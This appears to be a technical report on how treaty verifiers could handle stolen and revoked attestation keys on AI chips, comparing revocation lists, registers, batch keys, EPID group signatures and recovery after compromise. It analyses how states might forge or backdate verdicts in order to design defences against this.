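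A treaty verifier can wait for a revocation list, unlike most internet software, such as a browser that has to decide at once whether to show a page. A compliance verdict describes work that a chip has already done, under rules that concern months of computing, so the verifier can store the verdict and judge it when the list arrives a few days later. A short outage therefore does little harm to either side. There has to be a deadline, perhaps two weeks, or a state could delay judgment of its verdicts indefinitely. Because the lists are signed, the treaty body can send them by any route, including on a memory stick carried by an inspector, so a state that blocked them for a long time would find it hard to blame a technical fault.

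### Listing the valid keys instead

A certificate passes a revocation list check if it is absent from the list. If a thief uses a provisioner's stolen key to certify invented GPUs, the certificates' serial numbers will not be on any revocation list, so they will pass. Online checks may have the same weakness. Santesson and colleagues define "good" to mean, at a minimum, that no valid certificate with that serial number has been revoked, which does not necessarily mean that the authority ever issued one.

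On the open internet this is hard to avoid, because no single body knows every website's certificate. A treaty under which states declare their chips could do better by keeping a signed register of valid keys. The verifier would accept a chip only if its key was in the register. The register should list each chip's device identity public key alongside its serial number, so that the verifier would also reject a second certificate that used a real chip's serial number with a different key. Attestation keys would be a poor choice for the register because they change with the firmware.

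The revocation data need not be large. For a million chips, a revocation list containing all of them would take 40 MB at about 40 bytes an entry. If both sides hold the register and have numbered its entries, the authority can instead send one bit per chip, 1 for valid and 0 for revoked, for a total of 125 kB. Using two bits per chip would leave room for a suspended status and take 250 kB. An ordinary revocation list is smaller than the one-bit version if it has fewer than 3,125 entries, so when few chips are revoked, both methods need so little data that size is not a reason to prefer either. The advantage of status bits is that they take the same space even if a design flaw forces the authority to revoke half the fleet.

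An entry missing from a register makes a legitimate chip fail attestation, whereas an entry missing from a revocation list lets a stolen key pass. The mistake in the register is easier to discover because the chip's owner will complain. New chips would also have to wait for registration before they could attest. Registers need expiry dates too, because an old copy still contains keys that the authority has since removed, which makes it as dangerous as an old revocation list. Even with a register, a key stolen from a registered chip passes until somebody detects the theft.

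### Certificates that expire within days

An authority can avoid much of this process by issuing short-lived certificates. A chip in good standing gets a new certificate every week, and the authority revokes a key by not renewing its certificate. Verifiers need an accurate clock, but no revocation list or network connection. Renewing a million certificates a week is no burden, since it means signing fewer than two per second.

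In sample results that Intel published in June 2026, the certificate chain of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs expires on 31 December 9999, while the certificates for the driver and firmware reference values expire in late 2027. Old software therefore loses its approval with time, but a chip's identity effectively never expires, so a stolen device identity key remains valid until NVIDIA revokes it.

Weekly certificates would limit the last part of the exposure window to seven days, as a weekly list would. They would not speed up detection. If the chip renews its certificate by signing a request, a thief with the device identity key can do the same. The authority might notice two requests for one renewal, but a holder state can prevent the real chip from sending its request. Renewing only after an inspector has seen the chip would be safer, but certificates would then have to last from one visit to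 the next, which would remove their main advantage.

Dependence on the authority also grows. If a status server fails, verifiers can wait for it and use a saved list for a while. If an authority stops renewing certificates, for whatever reason, no chip under it can be attested after a week. States that distrust each other would probably find a register with a monthly or weekly status list easier to accept, because a missed update does less damage. The verifier's information goes stale, but the chips' certificates remain valid and the verifier can judge their stored verdicts later.

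### Verdicts signed before the revocation

By the time a revocation takes effect, the verifier may have accepted months of verdicts signed with the stolen key, and some of them may be forgeries.

The CRL format has an invalidity date field for this situation. Cooper defines it as the date on which the key is known or suspected to have been compromised, which may be earlier than the revocation date. If an entry had a revocation date of 20 October and an invalidity date of 3 July, the verifier would have been right to accept verdicts in August, given the lists it had then, but would now have to withdraw that acceptance. Its natural rule would be to keep everything signed before 3 July and reopen everything signed later.

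Whoever signs a verdict also chooses the date written in it. In September, a thief can date a forged verdict 14 May, and the signature will be as valid as one on a real verdict from May. If the verifier relies on that date, the thief can produce an unlimited number of verdicts dated within the safe period. In a dispute over a suspicious month in spring, a holder state could present a full set of favorable verdicts that it had signed the day before.

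To defeat backdating, the verifier has to know from its own records when a signature was made. The nonce gives an earliest time, since nobody can sign a number before the verifier has sent it. The verifier also needs the time of receipt as a latest time, because a thief could answer an old nonce months later. If the verifier sends a nonce at 10:00 on 14 May and records the signed verdict at 10:05, the signature was made in those five minutes.

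The record of receipt must be one that no party can quietly rewrite, including the verifier, which may be a rival state. A standard technique is to chain the entries with a hash function H. For verdict vᵢ, received at time tᵢ, the log stores

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, vᵢ, tᵢ),

so that each value depends on all the entries before it. If the log's operator sends the latest value to every treaty party each day, anyone who later alters the entry for 14 May will get a different value for 15 May and every day after, and the other parties will notice. An isolated data centre could take part without revealing its verdicts. It would send out only a hash of each verdict, with a random number mixed in so that nobody can guess the contents, and show the verdict itself to inspectors when they ask.

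With such a log, the verifier can keep every verdict it received before the theft, whatever the thief signs afterwards. It can also refuse any verdict that first appears after the theft but carries an earlier date. However, the log cannot separate true verdicts from forged ones when both arrived on time while the thief already had the key.

### When nobody knows the date of the theft

Investigators will often find that a key was stolen without finding out when. The verifier must then reopen every verdict received between the last date for which it has good evidence that the key was still secret and the date it stopped accepting the key.

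Good evidence that a key stayed secret is scarce. An isolation test that produced no forged signature is not enough, and a physical examination that found the package intact rules out only attacks that leave marks. If the suspect is the holder state, it is fairly safe to assume that the state did not have the key before it took delivery of the chip, as long as nobody passed it the key from the factory.

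Suppose a chip is delivered on 1 January and examined on 1 June, and the verifier stops accepting its certificate on 20 October. If the only plausible attack requires opening the package, the verifier reopens the 141 days of verdicts from 1 June onwards. If the key could have been extracted by measuring power consumption from outside, it must reopen all 292 days since delivery. A firmware update in between might narrow the range, but only if the verifier is confident that the thief did not also have the device identity key.

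When a verifier reopens a verdict, it stops counting the verdict as evidence, without presuming it false, and has to check other evidence about that chip in that period, such as electricity meters, network records or the chip's own store of signed records. This is slow work, and for small thefts it may be unnecessary. A verifier could add up the computing time behind all its reopened verdicts and investigate further only if the total, together with any other unexplained computing, is large enough to matter under the treaty. At the rate assumed earlier, one GPU could perform about 10²² operations in 292 days, a thousandth of a run of 10²⁵, so the total would be large enough with a thousand stolen keys.

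Old revocation lists have to be kept for as long as the verdicts are. Authorities may drop a certificate from their lists once it has expired, so Santesson and colleagues allow a status server to keep its information for longer, so that someone can still check whether a signature was reliable on the day it was made. Their example uses a retention period of seven years. A treaty body would probably want to keep its lists for the life of the treaty, which would take very little storage at 125 kB a week.

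A state could also lie about the date of a theft to overturn a true verdict. Suppose a chip has correctly reported a forbidden training run. The state holding the chip could then extract the key, leak it, and claim that a foreign agency had stolen it months earlier and forged the report. If the verifier accepted that date, the state could invalidate the evidence of its violation by compromising its own chip. Investigators can use the log to prove that the report existed before the leak, but they still have to determine whether the key had already been stolen by then. They should not take the invalidity date from the state's own account.

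## How many chips fall with one stolen key?

A revocation disables every chip whose attestations depend on the revoked certificate. On the H100, where each chip has its own keys, that is one chip. A maker can also install the same attestation key on a whole batch, but then the whole batch loses its attestation if that key is stolen. Group signatures partly avoid the choice between individual and shared keys. Each chip has its own secret but signs on behalf of a group, so the verifier can tell that a member signed but not which one.

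Revocation is narrowest when every chip under a treaty has its own key, because revoking a stolen key then affects only one chip. But a verifier can recognise an individual key wherever it is used, and some of the chips will be in places that a state wants to keep secret.

### What individual keys give away

Suppose messages signed with 2,000 keys have always come from a university data centre, then start coming from an air force base. The verifier, which may be a rival state, now knows that the base has acquired 2,000 GPUs, and when. If the messages then show three times the chips' usual computing time for a week, the verifier may guess that the base is preparing something. It can learn all this just by keeping the messages the treaty entitles it to receive.

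With a batch key, the verifier can tell only that some chip in the batch signed. If the batch includes chips at both the university and the base, the verifier can't detect the move from the signatures. Group signatures can hide the move equally well.

This secrecy makes verification harder because the verifier cannot tell whether a hundred signatures came from a hundred chips or from one, so it cannot add up each chip's hours. It can check only the total for the batch, and only if it knows how many chips the batch contains.

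### Android's batch keys

Google chose shared keys for Android phones, where a banking app, for example, may want proof that it is running on a genuine, unmodified device. From Android 8.0, phone makers had to install a batch attestation key from Google on each phone during manufacture, as Barnes and Willden (2019) explain in *Trust but verify attestation with revocation*. Each key had to cover at least 100,000 phones so that it couldn't be used to identify a particular one. That figure comes from the FAQ of GrapheneOS, a version of Android, as quoted by a user in the forum thread *GrapheneOS version 2025012600 released* (2025).

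Google publishes a list of revoked and suspended keys, with a reason for each, such as key compromise or a software flaw.

Thieves did obtain some of the keys, and they did not need to open a chip. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* describes how the keys leaked. Many makers delivered the key to the phone in a file, called a keybox, that only that phone's secure hardware could decrypt. For testing, the hardware could also accept an unencrypted file. Google forbids unencrypted keyboxes in phones for sale, but it cannot fully automate the check and relies partly on audits and makers' own declarations. Where a maker or supplier broke the rule, anyone who obtained the file could load the key into other phones. People now trade such files, mostly to make modified phones pass as unmodified.

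When Google revokes a leaked key, every phone in the batch that shares it fails attestation, including those whose owners did nothing wrong. The Android Developers Blog (2022) acknowledged that this could have a large impact on consumers because more and more services relied on attestation. Only the manufacturer could repair these phones, according to XDA Developers' *Google’s Remote Key Provisioning will be mandated in Android 13*. A-SIT Plus gives no count of the phones affected.

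The size of the batch also affects the decision to revoke. According to A-SIT Plus, before Google updates its revocation list, it estimates how many devices the change would affect. Leaked keys in wide circulation reportedly stay valid for between a few days and two weeks, though this figure comes from user communities, a source A-SIT Plus treats with caution. Software vendors face a similar problem with groups of Intel processors. Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues argue in *SoK: SGX.Fail* that after a compromise, vendors must either lose many users or accept machines they cannot trust. A treaty body asked to revoke 100,000 of a great power's chips over one stolen key would surely hesitate longer than Google does.

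Google has since moved away from batch keys. Under remote key provisioning, which arrived with Android 12, the factory records a public key for each phone and installs no shared private key. Google then issues short-lived certificates over the internet. XDA Developers expected remote provisioning to become compulsory with Android 13, but A-SIT Plus gives Android 15. Each app gets a separate attestation key, so apps cannot recognise a phone by comparing keys. Google can also stop issuing certificates to phones running software it knows to be compromised, without affecting the rest of the batch.

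Phones thus became harder for apps to track, and each revocation affected fewer phones. The scheme depends on an issuing service that can recognise each phone. A phone owner may accept this, but a state may find it much less acceptable if its rival has a say in running the service.

### A floor of 100,000 devices

The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for website security keys, uses the same number. In a discussion of W3C's login standard, Ackermann (2019) proposed wording under which a batch should be large enough to protect users' privacy and small enough to limit the damage if somebody steals the key. As an example he cited FIDO's requirement that at least 100,000 devices share an attestation key. (The manufacturer Yubico, in *WebAuthn Attestation and Authenticator Metadata*, presents the figure as guidance rather than an obligation.)

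This rule sets only a minimum, so on its own it doesn't limit how many devices one revocation can affect. In Ackermann's example, a maker puts one key in ten million devices, and all of them have to be revoked when one is compromised. Lindemann (2019) also proposed an upper limit, perhaps several million, because a key shared by more devices is a more attractive target.

Langley, of Google, reported that some makers' devices did not appear to meet the minimum, and said the Chrome browser would probably replace their certificates with random ones so that websites could not track users. A state can check its own chips in a similar way by reading their certificates and confirming that they are the same.

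The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Authenticator Security Requirements* (2026), a review draft, makes an exception for security keys that companies buy for their staff. Each of these devices may identify itself individually, using its own private key. In one version of the scheme, the vendor installs a list of the services that may ask for this identification, and the customer cannot change the list. An AI chip could likewise identify itself only to the treaty verifier and use a shared key with everyone else. This would keep cloud customers and third states from tracking the chip, but not the verifier, the party the holder state worries about most.

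### How a chip can sign anonymously

Intel's Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID) is a group signature scheme designed for hardware. A group has one public key and many private keys, one for each chip. Brickell and Li, in *Enhanced Privacy ID from Bilinear Pairing for Hardware Authentication and Attestation* (2010), set out how it works:

1. When a chip joins the group, it picks a secret number f. The issuer signs a credential for f without learning what f is.
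2. To sign a message, the chip picks a base B and computes K = Bᶠ. The pair (B, K) goes into the signature, and K acts as a pseudonym. Working backwards from K to f is infeasible.
3. The chip adds a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement is that the chip holds a valid credential for the same f that produced K.
4. The verifier checks the proof with the group's public key.

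If the chip picks a new random base each time, K is different each time and nobody, including the issuer, can tell whether two signatures came from the same chip. If it uses a fixed base, such as a number derived from the verifier's name, K is the same each time, so the verifier can recognise the chip when it signs again. Two verifiers with different names still cannot tell whether they have seen the same chip. Intel let software developers choose between random and named bases when they registered for its attestation service.

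The isolation test would not work with random bases, because any signature that arrived while the chip was unplugged could have come from another member of the group. A named base makes the test work by letting the inspector read the chip's pseudonym before unplugging it.

### Three kinds of EPID revocation

The authority can revoke a private key, a signature or a whole group. The amounts of work below are for each entry on the revocation list. The main unit of work in the scheme is an exponentiation, raising a number to a very large power.

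| What the authority lists | Evidence it needs | Work for each signing chip | Work for the verifier | Chips lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A private key | The key itself | None | 1 exponentiation | One |
| A signature | One signature by the stolen key | 3 exponentiations | 2 exponentiations | One |
| A group | Grounds for distrusting the whole group | None | A lookup | All members |

To revoke a leaked private key, the authority publishes its f. For every signature it receives, the verifier computes Bᶠ and checks whether the result equals K. It can run the same check on its archive to pick out earlier verdicts signed with the stolen key and leave the rest of the group's verdicts alone. The chip's owner loses the anonymity of every past signature, which Brickell and Li intended as a penalty.

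If the thief is the holder state, it will not publish f. The authority can instead revoke the key by listing the (B, K) pair from a signature it knows the thief made. In Brickell and Li's example, a pirate uses a stolen key to obtain a decryption key for films, then builds the decryption key into copying software. Investigators extract the decryption key from the software and look up which signature was used to request it. In a treaty, a successful isolation test would supply the thief's signature.

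From then on, every signature from a chip in the group must include a proof that the chip did not make the listed signature. Nobody who holds the stolen key can produce this proof. But nobody can apply the new list to older signatures, because they contain no proof about the new entry. If the chips used random bases, the verifier cannot tell which of its stored verdicts relied on signatures made with the stolen key, and it may have to reopen the verdicts for the whole group.

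The proofs take time, but probably not too much for a treaty. *Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID)*, a slide presentation by Brickell and Li, gives less than 20 milliseconds for a signature and less than 10 more for each signature on the revocation list. A list of 1,000 entries would therefore add up to ten seconds to every attestation, which is too slow for a website login but would hardly matter for a chip that reports once a day. The verifier has more work because it must check the proofs from every chip. If checking also takes 10 milliseconds per entry, a million attestations a day would require about 116 processors running around the clock. When a list grows too long, Brickell and Li would create a new group and move into it the members that can prove they are not on the list.

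They expect revocation to be rare because extracting a key requires a physical attack on one device at a time. That expectation was reasonable for consumer hardware, but it is less reasonable when the attacker is a state that can practise on its own chips.

Checking whether a group has been revoked takes almost no work, but revoking a group does by far the most damage. *OPERA* (Chen, Zhang and Lai, 2019) reports that Intel assigned processors of the same type and security version to the same group, with millions of machines in each. It also reports that Intel collects a unique identifier from each processor when it issues the key, though the signatures reveal only the group. *SGX Remote Attestation Is Not Sufficient* (Swami, 2017) examined how Intel used EPID and reached largely negative conclusions about the anonymity Intel claimed. A state that depended on such a scheme would want its own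 experts to inspect how keys are issued as well as the mathematics.

Newer Intel processors do not support EPID, according to Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation*. EPID's replacement uses conventional signatures, which customers can check with downloaded certificates instead of asking Intel each time.

### The price of a large batch

Suppose N chips form batches of B, and thieves extract keys from k chips picked at random. One theft hits a given batch with probability B/N, so the batch escapes all k thefts with probability (1 − B/N)ᵏ. The expected share of chips that the authority has to revoke is therefore

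1 − (1 − B/N)ᵏ.

For a fleet of one million chips:

| Chips per key | Revoked after 10 thefts | Revoked after 100 thefts | Thefts until half the fleet is revoked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 65% | over 99.99% | 7 |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 63% | 69 |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 693 |
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 500,000 |

If batches are FIDO's minimum size, ten key thefts disable about 651,000 chips, nearly all of which have not been tampered with. The formula assumes that each theft takes separate work, so it does not cover a flaw shared by all chips of the same design.

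Large batches also make cheating easier, which the table doesn't show. With individual keys, a state that hides a training run on 5,000 of its 500,000 chips has to open all 5,000, and if extraction leaves marks, 300 random inspections have a 95% chance of finding at least one opened chip. If 100,000 chips share each key, the state has to open only one chip, and the chance falls to 0.06%. Even batches of 1,000, which look harmless in the table, would take away most of the value of physical inspection, because the state would have to open only five chips and the chance of finding one would be 0.3%.

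When chips share a key, the verifier must also reopen more verdicts after a theft. In the earlier example of a theft with no known date, it took about a thousand stolen keys to leave a gap the size of a 10²⁵-operation training run. With batches of 1,000 chips, one stolen key is enough. If a rule set its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, batches would have to stay well below 1,000 chips, whereas FIDO's minimum is 100,000.

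### One key per site

Chips in the same data centre could share a key. The verifier would learn which site a verdict came from, but not which chip produced it or how the operator moves chips within the site. Revoking the key would affect all the chips at that site and no others. A chip moved to another site would need that site's key installed, so the issuer would learn of the move.

Because sites differ in size, the formula for equal batches underestimates the loss. Suppose a million chips are spread across 100 sites, with 50,000 at each of the ten largest and the rest divided evenly among the other 90. The average batch is 10,000 chips, for which the table gives a loss of 9.6% after ten thefts. The expected loss is 23%, because a randomly chosen chip is more likely to be at a large site. Splitting the large sites into smaller batches reduces the loss but reveals more about the sites, because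 a verifier that sees 50 batch keys of 1,000 chips each can estimate the site's size.

### A tree of groups

The keys could instead form a tree. Suppose about a million chips (2²⁰) make up one group, which splits into halves, then quarters, and so on down to groups of one chip. Every group has a key, and each chip holds the keys of the 21 groups it belongs to. Normally all chips sign with the key they all share.

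If a thief copies the 21 keys from one chip, the authority revokes those 21. Every other chip still has at least one key that the thief lacks, and it signs with the key for its largest remaining group. Half the fleet now signs as a group of 524,288, a quarter as a group of 262,144, and so on. Only the compromised chip loses its attestation, but its nearest neighbour has only its individual key left, so it loses all its anonymity. An attacker who wanted to expose the fleet could steal keys from one chip in each eighth of the tree, which would leave no group larger than 65,536.

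Unlike EPID, this works with ordinary signatures, but the authority has to know which chip the thief opened. A forgery signed with the fleet's key could come from any of a million chips. The authority can revoke that key alone, make each chip sign with the key for its half of the fleet, and wait for the next forgery, but these steps narrow the search only if investigators can recognise a forgery each time.

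### Individual keys under changing names

Pseudonymous individual keys look more promising. Apple issues a separate attestation certificate for each login credential on a device, and the certificate doesn't identify the device to websites. Janssen Project's *Platform Authenticator Support* notes that this avoids revoking a whole batch because one device was compromised.

EPID can do something similar for a treaty if the base changes on a schedule. Brickell and Li suggest that a film service could change its base every day, so that it would notice if two machines used the same stolen key on the same day. A treaty verifier might derive its base from its own name and the month, which would give each chip a new pseudonym every month. During March the verifier could count the active chips and add up each one's hours, but it would have to start again in April.

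The state would still reveal how many chips are active each month, but a treaty that limits computing requires roughly that information anyway. It would also reveal when chips move between sites within a month. Adding the site's name to the base would hide these moves, but then one stolen key could sign at two sites at once under two pseudonyms without the verifier noticing. Pseudonyms also do little to hide chips that move together. If 2,000 chips disappear from one site at the end of March and 2,000 appear at another on 1 April, the verifier can infer that the chips probably moved.

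### When the attacker chooses the chips

A thief with a purpose will not pick chips at random. For a million chips and ten thefts, the designs compare as follows:

| Design | What the verifier can recognise | Chips revoked, random thefts | Chips revoked, chosen thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual keys | Each chip, always | 10 | 10 |
| Monthly pseudonyms | Each chip, for a month | 10 | 10 |
| Tree of groups | A group, which shrinks after thefts | 10 | 10 |
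| Batches of 1,000 | The batch | about 10,000 | 10,000 |
| One key per site, as above | The site | about 228,000 | 500,000 |
| Batches of 100,000 | The batch | about 651,000 | 1,000,000 |

The rows for pseudonyms and trees hold only if the authority can tie each theft to a key, a signature or a chip. Otherwise, it may have to revoke the whole group.

The number of chips affected understates the danger of using one key per site. An attacker who cares about a single military data centre can make the whole site unattestable by stealing one key. If the site's 10,000 chips each had their own key, stealing ten keys would make only 0.1% of them unattestable.

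If rival states own chips that share a key, one state could sabotage the other's chips. This may happen if a maker assigns keys in order of production. A state that owns one chip from a batch of 100,000 could extract the key and leak it, and the authority would have to revoke the other 99,999 chips, most of which might belong to the rival. The attacker would lose one chip, and nobody could tell from the leaked key which chip it came from. Whoever assigns the keys should therefore make sure that no two states share one.

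## When must a whole fleet be revoked, and can it be restored?

Giving each chip its own key confines a theft to one chip only if stealing the next key takes as much work as stealing the first. If the second theft is much easier, the first is a reason to distrust every chip of the same design. The authority then has to consider revoking the whole fleet, meaning every chip of a given model, maker or state.

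### Thefts that count against every chip

The 2025 attacks on server processors required about $1,000 of equipment, and the later version took about 15 minutes, according to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. If an AI chip had a weakness that could be exploited with the same equipment in the same time, a holder state that wanted to forge verdicts for 5,000 chips would need 1,250 hours of work. Ten technicians, each with a set of equipment, could finish in 16 working days.

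A predictable key generator is worse, because the thief doesn't need to touch a chip. A chip should choose its private key from so many possibilities that nobody can try them all. If a faulty generator starts from only 2³² possible values, or about 4.3 billion, a thief can compute the public key for each value and look it up among the published certificates. A computer that tries 10,000 values a second finishes in about five days, and that one search exposes every chip that uses the generator. Inspectors would find no signs of tampering. Intel's *Breaking the Root of Trust*, a review of hardware vulnerabilities from 2023 to 2025, has a category for failures of randomness that lead to compromised keys.

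Chips with individual keys may also share a secret that protects those keys. Intel (2026) describes a possible case in Gemini Lake, a family of low-cost PC processors. On 31 March 2026, a researcher affiliated with the security firm Positive Technologies claimed to have extracted a "global wrapping key", which decrypts each device's own key. CyberMaterial had earlier relayed a researcher's statement that all chips of one microarchitecture share this key. If both claims are right, a thief still has to obtain each chip's encrypted key but can then decrypt it. Intel has published guidance but plans no additional mitigations for these products. That may be reasonable for old PCs, but before registering a chip, a treaty body should find out whether its maker has used such a key.

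When a thief steals an issuing authority's key, the chips' own keys stay secret, but verifiers still have to stop trusting the authority's certificate, so every chip that depends on it fails attestation. If the treaty body registered the chips' public keys before the theft, a new authority can sign new certificates for the same keys without anyone visiting the chips. Without a register, nobody can be sure which public keys belong to real chips.

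### One key or all of them?

Revoking only the keys that investigators know about achieves little if attackers can easily extract more. Intel refreshed its revocation lists twelve days after the TEE.fail demonstration, but the attackers could have extracted a replacement key in 15 minutes.

Fleet-wide revocation stops the forgeries, but it may do more harm than they would. If a state forges verdicts for 5,000 chips in a fleet of a million, revoking the fleet means the authority also loses the verdicts of the other 995,000. Revocation could even make cheating easier, because once no chip in the fleet can produce an acceptable verdict, the state no longer needs to forge any.

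The trade-off can be written as a rough inequality. Let q be the probability that a holder state exploits the flaw before somebody repairs it, H the harm if it succeeds, r the chance that other evidence would expose it anyway, and L the cost of losing attestation for the whole fleet until the repair. Revocation is worthwhile if

q(1 − r)H > L.

Nobody can estimate H or q reliably, but the formula shows which factors matter. Good electricity meters and network records raise r, which weakens the case for revocation, but they also lower L, because the verifier can manage without attestation for longer. L also depends heavily on how long the repair takes. If a firmware update will arrive in two weeks, suspension is probably enough. If the repair takes years, revoking the fleet and leaving the flaw open both do much more harm.

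At $100 of labour per key, forging verdicts for 5,000 chips costs $500,000, while the chips cost $150 million at $30,000 each. Keys are then no obstacle to a state that can afford a forbidden training run. At $50,000 per key, the forgeries would cost $250 million, more than the chips, and the authority could reasonably keep revoking keys one at a time.

A treaty could set the criteria for revoking a whole fleet before anyone knows whose chips have a flaw. Revoking the whole fleet should require three conditions. First, someone has demonstrated the attack on a real chip or shown mathematically that the keys are predictable. Second, forging verdicts for a forbidden training run would cost little compared with the chips it would use. Third, inspectors cannot use something like a production date or an unbroken seal to tell exposed chips from sound ones. If they can, the authority can revoke just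 the exposed group.

The authority could also accept verdicts from a flawed design, but only when other evidence supports them. Intel's attestation service similarly reports whether a processor is fully trusted, needs a change of settings or extra protection in software, or is out of date, and the customer decides which results to accept.

### Recovery by security version

Makers can restore a fleet remotely if the flaw is in firmware and the chip's deepest secret is still safe. Each firmware release has a security version number, v, which the maker raises when it fixes a serious flaw. The chip computes its key from a permanent secret S and the version number:

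Kᵥ = F(S, v).

F is a one-way function, so a thief who has copied K₇ cannot work out S or K₈. Recovery then goes like this:

1. The maker fixes the flaw and releases firmware with version 8.
2. The operator installs it, and the chip derives K₈.
3. The maker issues a certificate for the new key.
4. Verifiers stop accepting version 7.

Old firmware must be unable to derive K₈, or a thief could reinstall version 7 and use its flaw to extract the new key.

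Intel uses this approach for its server processors. The key used to certify a processor's attestation keys is unique to both the processor and the version of its trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. The processor also has an identifier that stays the same across these versions. The older EPID scheme had an equivalent. Intel's *TCB Recovery Flow* explains that a machine moves into a new EPID group when its security version increases, and that software on the machine then obtains a new key automatically.

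The method fails if the thief has copied S, since the thief can then derive K₈ as easily as the chip can.

It also fails if the flaw is in the hardware. According to the forum post, no update to a processor's microcode (its built-in low-level code) can repair the memory encryption exposed in 2025, so the weakness lasts as long as the processor. Even after such a processor installs the latest firmware, an attacker can extract its new key with the same $1,000 kit. Intel and AMD class the attack as out of scope, so neither offers a repair.

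A treaty makes recovery politically harder because the holder state has to install new code on every chip soon after somebody has found a flaw, and the company supplying the code may be based in a rival state. The holder state might reasonably want its own experts to examine the code first, which would prolong the recovery.

### How quickly do machines get updates?

Commercial experience with Intel's SGX suggests that recovery by security version is slow. Van Schaik and colleagues looked up when six motherboard vendors posted updates for six prominent SGX vulnerabilities. The vendors had covered half of their product lines about 52 days after a vulnerability became public. Some products had an update before then, and others never got one.

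SGX's security assumptions partly cause the delay. SGX treats the operating system as a possible attacker, so Intel cannot rely on ordinary software updates and distributes its microcode through the BIOS, the firmware that starts a computer. A faulty BIOS update can damage the motherboard, so vendors test each one separately for each product. Owners then often have to install the update by hand. The researchers could not measure how many owners did, but they suspect many machines remain vulnerable.

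Verifiers often wait too. Intel warns that a service could lose a large share of its users if processors became "out of date" as soon as a recovery took effect, so Intel uses grace periods to give them time to update. In one case this left a known vulnerability open for months. The SGX.Fail website, *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, gives the dates for this vulnerability, called ÆPIC Leak. Its discoverers told Intel in December 2021 and published it on 9 August 2022. Intel first planned the recovery for 7 March 2023, then brought it forward to 29 November 2022. For the 112 days between publication and recovery, the attack code was public and vulnerable machines could still pass attestation.

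A company can decide never to refuse old versions. PowerDVD, a CyberLink program that plays ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs, used SGX to protect the keys that decrypt films. Few PCs supported SGX, and requiring a BIOS update would have excluded more customers, so the program accepted machines that Intel's service reported as out of date. The researchers extracted the attestation keys from one such machine with an attack called Foreshadow and used them to sign their own attestations. CyberLink's server accepted these as genuine, which let the researchers obtain the film keys on a computer without SGX protection. SGX.Fail predicted that PowerDVD would continue to trust unpatched machines.

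The developers of the Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps transactions private, chose security over access, but late. Every machine on the network held the same master secret inside SGX. On 1 October 2022 the researchers confirmed that ÆPIC Leak could expose it, and three days later the developers blocked all new machines from joining. On 2 November they readmitted unaffected processor types, and after Intel's recovery they could also admit patched machines. By then an attacker could already have saved an encrypted copy of the secret to decrypt later. The developers estimated that 4% of the machines registered before the freeze were potentially vulnerable, though this figure excludes attackers who took care to stay hidden.

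A treaty body could suspend the whole fleet, then reopen it in the order the Secret Network used, readmitting unaffected chip models at once and the others as their operators install the update. Updates should go faster than they did on home PCs because professional staff run the large AI clusters, but an operator might not want to interrupt a training run that has been going for weeks.

Someone also has to set the minimum version. Intel numbers its recoveries and lets a verifier request the verification data for an earlier one, so two verifiers can judge the same processor by different standards. A treaty would need one number for everyone. The requirement can also be wrong. After an oversight in one update, *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update* reported that Intel's service had been requiring a BIOS-level update for some processors when a less demanding one should have been enough.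 Once Intel stops servicing a processor, its attestations no longer get any positive result from the next recovery onward. If a treaty adopted a maker's policy unchanged, the maker's support schedule would determine how long a state's chips could prove compliance.

### A chip cannot vouch for itself

If a thief may have a chip's permanent secret, no exchange over a network can restore trust in the chip, because the authority cannot tell whether a request for a new key comes from the chip or from the thief's laptop.

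In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a post on Intel's public forum, the user Elod asked what recovery Intel supports, how long it takes, and whether a physical audit followed by locking up the machine would be enough. TDX, like SGX, protects software on Intel processors, and the PCK is the key that vouches for a processor's attestation keys. Elod was particularly worried about second-hand processors, because a previous owner might have extracted the keys years earlier. The thread shows no reply.

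An inspector therefore has to go to the chip. The inspector would check the serial number and packaging, connect directly, and have the chip generate a new key pair internally, then record the public key and sign a statement for the register. This works only if the chip can replace its identity key. The H100 cannot, because its key is in fuses.

Suppose the procedure takes five minutes a chip. A million chips would then take five million minutes, or about 83,300 hours. Fifty teams working eight hours a day provide 400 hours a day, so they would finish in about 208 days if they worked every day. With a five-day week, they would need almost ten months.

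| Assumption | Time for a million chips |
|---|---|
| 50 teams, five minutes a chip | 208 days |
| 200 teams, five minutes a chip | 52 days |
| 50 teams, ten minutes for a server with eight chips | 52 days |
| 50 teams, 1,000 chips a year each | 20 years |

The last row uses the rate that Shavit assumed as a minimum for one inspector. At that rate, an inspector working a normal year has about two hours per chip, including travel and a proper examination. Five minutes is enough to connect a cable and record a key, but hardly enough to check a package for signs of tampering. The realistic figure probably lies between the extremes, depending on how closely the inspectors have to look.

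If ten sites hold half the fleet, the teams can restore half of it with very little travel by visiting those sites first. If the flaw is in the hardware, they should leave each chip under a seal or continuous guard, because otherwise the holder can extract the new key once they have gone.

Commercial users face the same difficulty on a smaller scale. In a scheme called Proof of Cloud, human witnesses confirm that a particular hosting company controls a particular processor. The Ritual employee wrote in the forum post that this does not scale, since somebody has to check every processor.

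### Intel's platform ownership endorsement

The signed statement of custody that Intel is developing for hosting companies is called a platform ownership endorsement. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, draft of 23 July 2026) sets out its format, which ties a named owner to the identifier of one processor platform. The signer is the owner, a cloud company or whoever manages the machines, but not Intel. A verifier accepts the owner's name only if the identifier in the endorsement matches the one in the attestation.

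The identifier also makes it possible to recover from a theft. If the operator performs a factory reset, the platform gets a new identifier, and endorsements for the old one no longer apply to it. A thief with a copy of the old key can still sign attestations, but a verifier that requires a current endorsement can reject them once the old endorsement has expired or the verifier has stopped accepting it. The draft has no way to revoke a single endorsement. Endorsements expire instead, after five years by default in Intel's tool, although Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods. An issuer can also use a separate intermediate authority for each fleet and revoke that authority's certificate to cancel all of the fleet's endorsements at once.

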